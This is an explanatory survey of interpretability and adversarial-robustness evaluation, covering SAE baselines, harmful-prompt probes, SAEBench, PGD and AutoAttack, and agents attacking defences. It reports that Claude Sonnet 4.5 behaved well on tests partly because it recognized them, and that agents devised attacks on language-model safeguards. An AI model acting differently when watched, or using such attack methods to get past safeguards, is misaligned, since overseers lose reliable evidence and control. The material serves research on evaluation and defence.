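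On Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored about 0.6 on that model, but prompting did better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums and also tested it on a second layer and four more forums, so the result isn't just a product of the tuning. Even with the old labels, the latents they selected steered better than random ones.

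But the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and the new ones seem easier. Prompting also improved on them, possibly because "baseball" is simpler to understand than many of the old labels. LoRA might improve too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun it. Their strongest evidence, that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting under the new labels, uses only the rating for including the concept. Wu and colleagues say that they chose a steering strength for each concept in AxBench, so a single strength for all latents, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest AxBench used, can't explain the gap. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

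Later work has combined many latents instead of using one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested several ways of choosing them, using five random seeds. For sentiment on Llama-2-7B, the best version succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for difference in means. On a task testing how Gemma-2-2B handles conflicting knowledge, the best SAE version scored 60.1% and difference in means scored 60.3%. Liu and colleagues compared their method with two other kinds of steering but not with prompting, the strongest method in AxBench.

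AxBench tested every method on the same concepts with a tuned strength, but it used SAE latents that nobody had selected for steering. Better selection improved the SAE results noticeably, so the original scores understate what SAEs can do. The comparisons in the replies favor SAEs, because they set improved SAEs against old scores for the alternatives. Settling the ranking would require running the improved SAEs, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting on the same concepts with the same judge.

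### Baselines that a program can keep ready

Many of these baselines are standard enough to keep in a permanent library. For classification, a program could run the five methods from the quiver, plus word counts and text length, on any labelled dataset. For steering, it could run prompting, LoRA and difference in means on any list of concepts. It could also train frozen SAEs alongside a new one. The program would need the data, access to the model's activations, a list of settings for each method and a test set held back until the choice is final.

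Researchers already reuse AxBench in this way. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) kept AxBench's judge prompts unchanged and chose each concept's learning rate using results on the other 499, so no concept influenced its own rate. It tried six rates for the adapter it was studying and four for LoRA. A script could easily flag this small imbalance.

The library of baselines needs strong methods as well as familiar ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used the AxBench score to test steering towards different levels of learning goals, such as understanding or evaluating. For "understand", its new method scored 0.950, which was 0.198 higher than difference in means (0.752) but only 0.043 higher than a stronger baseline that didn't use sparse features (0.907).

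Researchers had to think of other baselines for the particular case. Kantamneni and colleagues had to notice that the SAE probes used the whole text while the baselines used only its last token, and Nanda had to suspect that an ordinary probe could reveal the punctuation problem. Now that both ideas are public, a program can apply them to the next SAE. It can also count the settings that each method gets, but an equal count doesn't mean equal effort. AxBench tried 14 strengths for the SAE latents, but the SAE method needed a better way of choosing latents, which no search over strengths would have found.

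## Testing whether an explanation helps with a practical task

A method can beat every baseline on a score that only interpretability researchers care about. SAE developers, for example, have competed to lower reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, but nobody outside the field needs reconstructed activations. A *practical task* is a job that people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging requests for help with a crime. Tests on practical tasks still need strong baselines, but beating them matters even to people who don't care how the method works.

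According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't tell what a lower error would allow anyone to do. The team learned far more once it tried practical tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on that team looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might favour SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible.

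They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and expected SAEs to help most with unfamiliar kinds of prompts. An ordinary linear probe is *dense*, meaning it uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up many accidental patterns in its training data. A *k-sparse* probe uses only k SAE latents, which should help it ignore such patterns.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Some harmful prompts were disguised to get past a model's safety training, and some harmless ones contained harmful-looking text. Another 3,850 examples were *out-of-distribution*: they came from different datasets and used different disguises. The results were the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted:

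- The dense probe was nearly perfect everywhere, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples.
- 1-sparse probes did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data.
- With about 20 latents, k-sparse probes did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution ones.

The SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training SAEs on it from scratch worked about as well.

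Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on SAE reconstructions instead of on the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones, about 27 times as much. The SAEs had discarded information that the probes needed mainly for out-of-distribution prompts, so a test on held-out familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the damage.

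The SAEs did help to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. That probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Smith and colleagues think a simpler method could also have found these flaws, as Kantamneni and colleagues had shown for other datasets.

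As with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, a reader objected that even a perfect SAE might lose. In this case, the reason was that the model's concept of harmful intent could differ slightly from the labellers'. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, which would better test whether latents match the model's own concepts.

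Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening but wouldn't have changed course because of it alone, since one failure may just mean that the task was a poor fit for SAEs. However, other researchers had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

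### Locating a fact and changing it

It seems obvious that anyone who wants to change a fact in a model should first find out where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on *causal tracing*, which works like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
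2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more those layers carry information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

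If restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, their effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its inventors had used average tracing effects to choose the layer. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered correctly, and edited each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

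Facts were generally no easier to change at layers where their tracing effect was large, though they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

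These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran the comparison across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

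Hase and colleagues think causal tracing results can be correct without showing where to edit. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while an editor needs to know where a change will most affect the answer. Many layers may be able to store a fact even though only some do, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit at a layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there, although many studies had used edits to confirm such claims.

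Knowing where a model looks up facts can still help make an edit last. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than updating the whole model. So they looked for the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport quickly becomes accurate, which suggests the model looks up the fact there.

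Edits to these layers were more durable. The models were less likely to give the old answer to a multiple-choice question, and when retrained on half of the original facts, they recovered the other half more slowly or not at all. As a control, Guo and colleagues also edited randomly chosen layers of the same type. The result from Hase and colleagues still holds for causal tracing, but these findings limit how far it extends to other ways of locating facts.

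### Unreliable benchmarks

Comparing many methods on practical tasks by hand would take too long, so researchers turn the tasks into benchmarks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight evaluations and reports results for more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs were much better than others at keeping concepts separate, but researchers who compared only reconstruction error would have rejected them, because they were slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

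One SAEBench evaluation, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), is based on a practical problem. If a probe learns to recognize professions from biased data in which every doctor is a man, it will probably rely on gender. The benchmark switches off the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves at recognizing professions. A related evaluation, *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), tests whether switching off the latents for one profession harms only the probe for that profession.

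In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reported three simple tests of the benchmark itself:

- *Does the score rise as an SAE trains?* With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP scores both fell, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.
- *Does a perfect SAE come first?* On artificial activations with known features, the author built an SAE out of the right answers. At SCR's standard setting, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.
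- *Does the score stay the same when the evaluation is repeated?* With 50 latents switched off, TPP gave one SAE an average score of 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between runs. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 before anyone could trust the difference, which is almost as large as the score.

Small design choices were even harder to judge. The paper compared four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, training each with three random seeds. On several measures, including some settings of SCR and TPP, a different version scored best with each seed. A developer who trained each version only once could easily have reported an improvement that was due to luck.

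The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing that used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the older version's five. Single runs were enough to detect differences of less than 0.01, but similar designs were hard to tell apart with this evaluation too. The comparisons during training used only one language model, and real features may behave differently from artificial ones. Still, a low score on SCR or TPP is poor evidence against an SAE until someone explains why training lowers the scores.

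### Methods meant for discovery

A reliable benchmark can still test a method on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that SAEs have mostly underperformed on tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards a topic. People who already know the concept can label examples and train a probe, or mention the concept in a prompt, but neither is possible while they are still looking for it.

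For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. An earlier study led by Movva trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks." This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including prompting a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

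An unreliable latent does less harm when it suggests hypotheses than when it serves as a filter, because people can test the hypotheses without the SAE. For example, someone who suspects that protests matter can label headlines for protests and test the idea. A practical test of a discovery method is to count how many of its suggestions turn out to be true and see whether a method that needs fewer resources finds as many. Auditing games, in which investigators search for a goal that others have trained into a model, apply a similar test to AI systems. One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues agreed that SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they beat methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

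Another commenter expected interpretability to be most valuable when people know what the problem is but have no data that isolates it. The commenter had helped remove gender bias from a profession classifier by switching off SAE latents, without using examples labelled by gender. The idea behind SCR comes from this work. But deleting certain words from the text also worked well, so the commenter accepted that the task had been easier than expected.

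Some researchers worry that requiring a practical task discourages important work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the uses of the greatest breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's, are nearly impossible to foresee. Google DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to explore for only about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the finding. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind considers unusually good at exploratory work, also finds tasks more useful for checking a result at the end than for guiding the research.

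### Improvements to AI systems

Another test of the field is whether its findings have led to better models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says they have. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new visualization method for image classifiers to find one with record accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers later used the discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, to improve *state space models*, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. Potts also helped create AxBench, on which SAEs did badly, so he is not defending every interpretability method.

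The ImageNet example is a clear practical success, since anyone can measure a classifier's accuracy. But Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, such as studying why older ways of encoding word order didn't work for very long texts. Under a definition this broad, almost any improvement that began with someone studying a model would count. A list of successes also can't show how often such research leads to practical improvements, or what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

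Potts concedes that interpretability had no success story in safety yet in August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic earlier that year, people noticed it from the model's answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a finding about the model's internals to detect or fix the problem.

Lindsey's team soon provided a better candidate. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The rate turned out to have dropped because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When the team steered the model's activations away from this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. The steering direction came from a single pair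 of contrasting prompts, and according to Google DeepMind, SAEs did no better. The result holds only if the steering itself didn't cause the misaligned behaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

### Choosing the task

Once a task and a score exist, a program can run most of the evaluation. A single script runs all of SAEBench. Wang and colleagues timed six of its evaluations on two graphics processors, and each took 2 to 40 minutes per SAE after an initial setup. All six together took about 54 minutes for Gemma-2-2B and 138 minutes for Gemma-2-9B. A program could also test the benchmark by repeating it with new seeds, scoring partly trained SAEs and including an artificial case with a known perfect answer.

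Choosing the task takes judgement. Google DeepMind's team asks whether success on a task would make it more confident of progress towards the underlying goal. Suppose the goal is to catch AI systems that deceive people, and the task is to detect lies in a set of transcripts. A detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss every system that lies without admitting it. A program that searched for the highest score might well select that detector.

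The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been even easier to spoil. It measured the rate of misaligned behaviour with steering switched on. An automated search for the steering direction that raised this rate the most could have found one that made the model behave badly whether or not it recognized the test. The 8% rate is informative only if the researchers chose the direction because it reduced the model's awareness of being tested, not because it produced a high rate.

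## Adaptive attacks on claimed defences

A score on a fixed benchmark does not show whether a defence will keep attackers out, because attackers choose their own examples and look for ones that make the defence fail. The score usually indicates only how a method will do on examples similar to those in the benchmark. Researchers learned this mainly from image classifiers, where many published defences looked strong until somebody designed attacks specifically for them.

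### How an attack searches for a weakness

An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker must keep the change within a limit, ε (epsilon). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, researchers usually let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

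The most popular attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

1. Compute a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label.
2. Use the gradient to find out which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and take a small step that way.
3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, often 100 times or more, and see whether the label has changed.

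This is a *white-box* attack, which means that the attacker knows the network's weights. A *black-box* attacker sees only the outputs.

PGD needs a gradient that points in a useful direction, and a network can lack one without being robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple way for this to happen. Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 1 and "ship" 0. It converts these scores into probabilities, and "cat" gets e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

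Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the highest score the highest on every image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and rounds the other two probabilities to 0. Every term in the gradient has the probability of a wrong label as a factor, so the gradient is 0 too. PGD stays where it started, and the image counts as robust.

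Croce and Hein ran two improved versions of PGD on published networks. One used the usual loss. The other used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, and aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. These are the results for three CIFAR-10 networks, in percent:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Usual loss | Loss that ignores scale | Robust accuracy its inventors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
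| Atzmon and others (2019) | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang and others (2020) | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Madry and others (2018) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 47.0 |

Judged by the first attack alone, Pang's network would have ranked far above Madry's, although Pang's has no robustness at this ε. Both versions are standard attacks today, but in 2020 an attacker would have had to notice that the gradients were useless and pick a different loss. That kind of adjustment makes an attack adaptive. For Atzmon's network, Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the scores by a constant, which alone made ordinary PGD much more effective.

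### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common the problem was. They call a defence's gradients *obfuscated* when its design makes them useless. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. They left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one whose inventors claimed only black-box security.

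Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, without exceeding the limits that the inventors had set. They distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

- *Shattered gradients* come from a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and so does one at 0.431, so the gradient is 0. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but leave it out when computing the gradient. If the gradient then favours a brighter pixel, moving it by 0.03 takes it to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5.
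- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness, such as a random transformation of each image. The gradient from a single run can be misleading, so the attacker averages over many runs.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from long computations, such as a loop that cleans the image again and again. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

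These attacks reduced the accuracy of the six defences to between 0% and 9%, not counting any adversarial training combined with them. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Its underlying idea offers no protection in theory, but imperfections in its implementation interfered with the best attack.

The two remaining defences both used *adversarial training*, which means training a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Madry's network kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other kept only 15%, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Its gradients were still useful to the attacker, so useful gradients don't make a defence strong, though they do make its weaknesses easier to measure.

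Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with no limit on the changes. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a dog.
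- Random changes produce adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The signs that a defence has only made gradients less useful to an attacker are easy to look for, though they may not cover every case. One sign is that a black-box attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeds more often than a gradient-based one. This happened with *k-winners-take-all*, a 2020 defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The network's accuracy was 79.3% without an attack, and its inventors reported 52.4% under attack. When Croce and Hein tested it, one gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples, while a black-box attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

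### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded by attacking their own defences more seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no researchers tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences. The inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of these defences.

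Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked. They chose the defences to cover a variety of ideas and reported on every one, so they didn't select the failures afterwards. The teams behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed which part of the defence mattered, and built the simplest attack that might defeat that part. If it failed, they used what they had learned to improve it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defence's inventors had tried. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed.

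Another common mistake was to choose a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attacker needs an image that gets a wrong label and also gets past the detector. Suppose each of these goals has a score that is positive when the attacker achieves it, and the attack maximizes the sum. An image that scores 5 for the wrong label and −1 for getting past the detector has a sum of 4. The attack ranks it above an image that scores 1 on each goal, which has a sum of 2, although only the second image achieves both. Maximizing the smaller of the two scores would help, but a better search for the largest sum would not.

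Weak attacks also undermined defences when used in training. Many researchers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, the network never learns to handle those a better attack finds.

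No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack the following month, and it automated a good part of the work. The user doesn't have to choose any settings. It runs four attacks:

- PGD with the usual loss;
- PGD with the loss that ignores scale;
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
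- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Both PGD versions adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and restart from the best image so far.

The second loss is

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3),

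where z_y is the score of the right label, z_other is the highest score of any other label, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the cat photograph, this is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. After multiplying the scores by 1,000 it is −1,000 / 2,000, which is still −0.5, so the trick that stopped ordinary PGD has no effect. (The version that aims at particular wrong labels uses a slightly different formula with the same property.)

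Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13, including 8 where the gap was more than 30. One network that recognizes handwritten digits went from 64.25% to zero. On the one network where AutoAttack did not find a lower figure, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that needed far more computation. A fixed script therefore exposed several broken defences without anyone studying how they worked. Most of the originally reported figures were only slightly too high.

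Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and their own experiments show its limits. For defences with random components, they had to average the gradient over 20 runs and leave out FAB, because it stops so close to the point where the label changes that a little randomness can change the label back. AutoAttack also checks only whether the label changes, so it would have to be adapted to test a defence that rejects suspicious images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists the AutoAttack result for each defence next to its best known robust accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The second figure can include results from stronger attacks tailored to the defence.

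### What a failed attack proves

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it would label correctly after *any* change within the limit. An attack tries only some of these changes, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true value. For Pang's network, 89.5%, 31.4% and 0% were all upper bounds, but only 0% established the true value. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

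This asymmetry also makes it fair to run many attacks and keep the best result for each image. An adversarial example found by luck is still valid, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the altered image. By contrast, when Kantamneni and Engels took the highest test score across many classifiers, they rewarded luck.

A *certified defence* gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no change within a set limit can alter the label of a given image. For example, a classifier might compute 3x₁ − x₂ from two pixels and answer "cat" if the result is positive. For an image with pixels (0.5, 0.3), the result is 1.2. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, an attacker can reduce the result by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, by lowering the first pixel and raising the second. The result stays positive, so no attack of this size can work, however much the attacker knows. If each pixel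 can change by 0.4, the result can fall by 1.6 and become negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In a deep network, the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so researchers prove conservative bounds instead, which can still be tight. For one network trained on handwritten digits, a proof showed that robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%. The originally reported figure was 96.38%, measured with a weaker attack. AutoAttack lowered that figure but did not invalidate the proven bound.

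The guarantees of certified defences tend to be weak. One approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method needs a lot of computation and that its guarantees typically cover only changes so small that people would fail to notice larger ones. Adversarial training offers no such proof but has held up well against attacks. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack of Madry's network only from 47.0% to 44.0%. However, adversarial training is hard to scale to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change that weren't used in training. Certificates are also limited to specific kinds of change, so a proof about small changes to each pixel doesn't help if the attacker rotates the picture.

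### AI agents as attackers

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence. An AI agent could in principle work more like Tramèr and colleagues, reading a defence's code and adapting the attack to it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 on defences whose code they could get to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on attacking them.

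For each defence, the agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and has to return altered versions. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can score this without human judgement.

Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, got this far on the 51 real defences:

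| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Get the defence to run on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full attack | 11 |

So 29 of the 40 failures happened before the agent had a gradient to attack with. Many of these were ordinary software problems. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. But the agent also had trouble adapting its attacks to the defences. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that the agent could follow but that didn't lead to adversarial examples, it never found the remedy.

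Models did much better against the simplified defences than against the real ones. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences (75%) but only about 13% of the real ones. In the July 2025 conference version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. The best figures for a single newer model, Claude Opus 4, were 79% and 30%.

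Later work suggests that agents found tuning an attack easier than redesigning it. In a small experiment in *AttackPilot* (2025), an agent adjusted the settings of a PGD script and reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 45.0% to 7.1%. On another dataset its adjustments made no difference, and when it tried to turn the script into a more advanced attack, it introduced bugs and failed. A program that scores such tuning has to keep the limit on image changes (ε) constant, because an agent can always lower accuracy by raising it.

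By 2026, agents could also devise new attacks, at least on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods produced attacks on language-model safeguards that outperformed existing attacks. The 37% figure from 2025 therefore probably understates what agents can now do to image classifiers, especially since many of the failures came from old software. Stronger testing has also shown that the original evaluations of some language-model safeguards and unlearning methods overestimated their robustness, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

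How much an agent's failure to break a defence means depends on how often it breaks weak ones. Suppose that 90% of new defences are weak, that an agent breaks 37% of the weak ones, and that it has just failed to break a particular defence. The chance that this defence is weak is

(0.9 × 0.63) / (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1) = 0.85,

which is hardly lower than the 90% before the test. If the agent could break 95% of weak defences, the same failure would reduce the chance to about 31%. To use agents for this check, researchers therefore need to keep measuring them on defences with known weaknesses, including some that are too new for the agents to have read about.

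## Planting a known answer and checking whether the method finds it

Interpretability methods, too, need testing on cases with a known answer. Since nobody knows exactly what a large language model computes, researchers plant the answer themselves, as Korznikov and colleagues did when they made artificial activations for SAEs. The procedure is:

1. Plant the answer, for example by adding a watermark to some of the training images.
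2. Confirm from the model's behaviour that it uses what was planted.
3. Run the method without giving it, or the person using it, the answer.
4. Score the output against the answer.
5. Repeat with a model that has no planted answer, to count false alarms.

Step 2 matters because a model can ignore a cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. One earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and treated the background as the only correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) showed that a network trained on those images could also classify them from the animal alone, so a saliency map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

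### A watermark that the classifier has to use

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making everything except the planted cue useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and swapped each photograph's label with 50% probability, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then edited every image that now had a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that ignores the edit should get about 50% right, but 70 of 100 networks scored above 95%. With 200 test images, the chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

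The score is the share of a saliency map that falls in the edited region:

share = (sum of absolute values inside the region) / (sum over the whole image).

If the values in a map add up to 50, and 30 lies inside the region, the share is 60%. For these networks it should be close to 100%, while a random map would score about the percentage of the image that the region covers. The best of five methods was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the pixels. It averaged 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, which is only about halfway between a random map's score and a perfect one: (69 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.48.

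The region has to include every place where an edit could appear, even in images without one, because a network can infer a negative label from a missing watermark. The saliency maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why the network made a negative prediction.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network they trained was over 97% accurate, and because the labels were random, it must have used these words. People often treat a network's *attention weights*, which determine how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, as a measure of importance. Attention did badly on this test, since the planted words made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention.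 The test was passable, because *rationale models*, which select a few words and classify the text from those alone, found the planted words almost perfectly in nearly every setting.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used pairs of networks instead. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, while the second's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good saliency map should therefore give the dog much more weight in the first network. Grad-CAM showed this contrast most clearly among the saliency methods, whereas guided backpropagation produced much the same outline of the dog even when the dog mattered less.

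### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

The researchers running these tests know where to look, but someone checking a medical classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this second situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used a *spurious cue*, which predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age.

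To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added the tag to images that the network had assigned to other age groups and measured what share it now assigned to the pre-puberty group. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every cue they tested.

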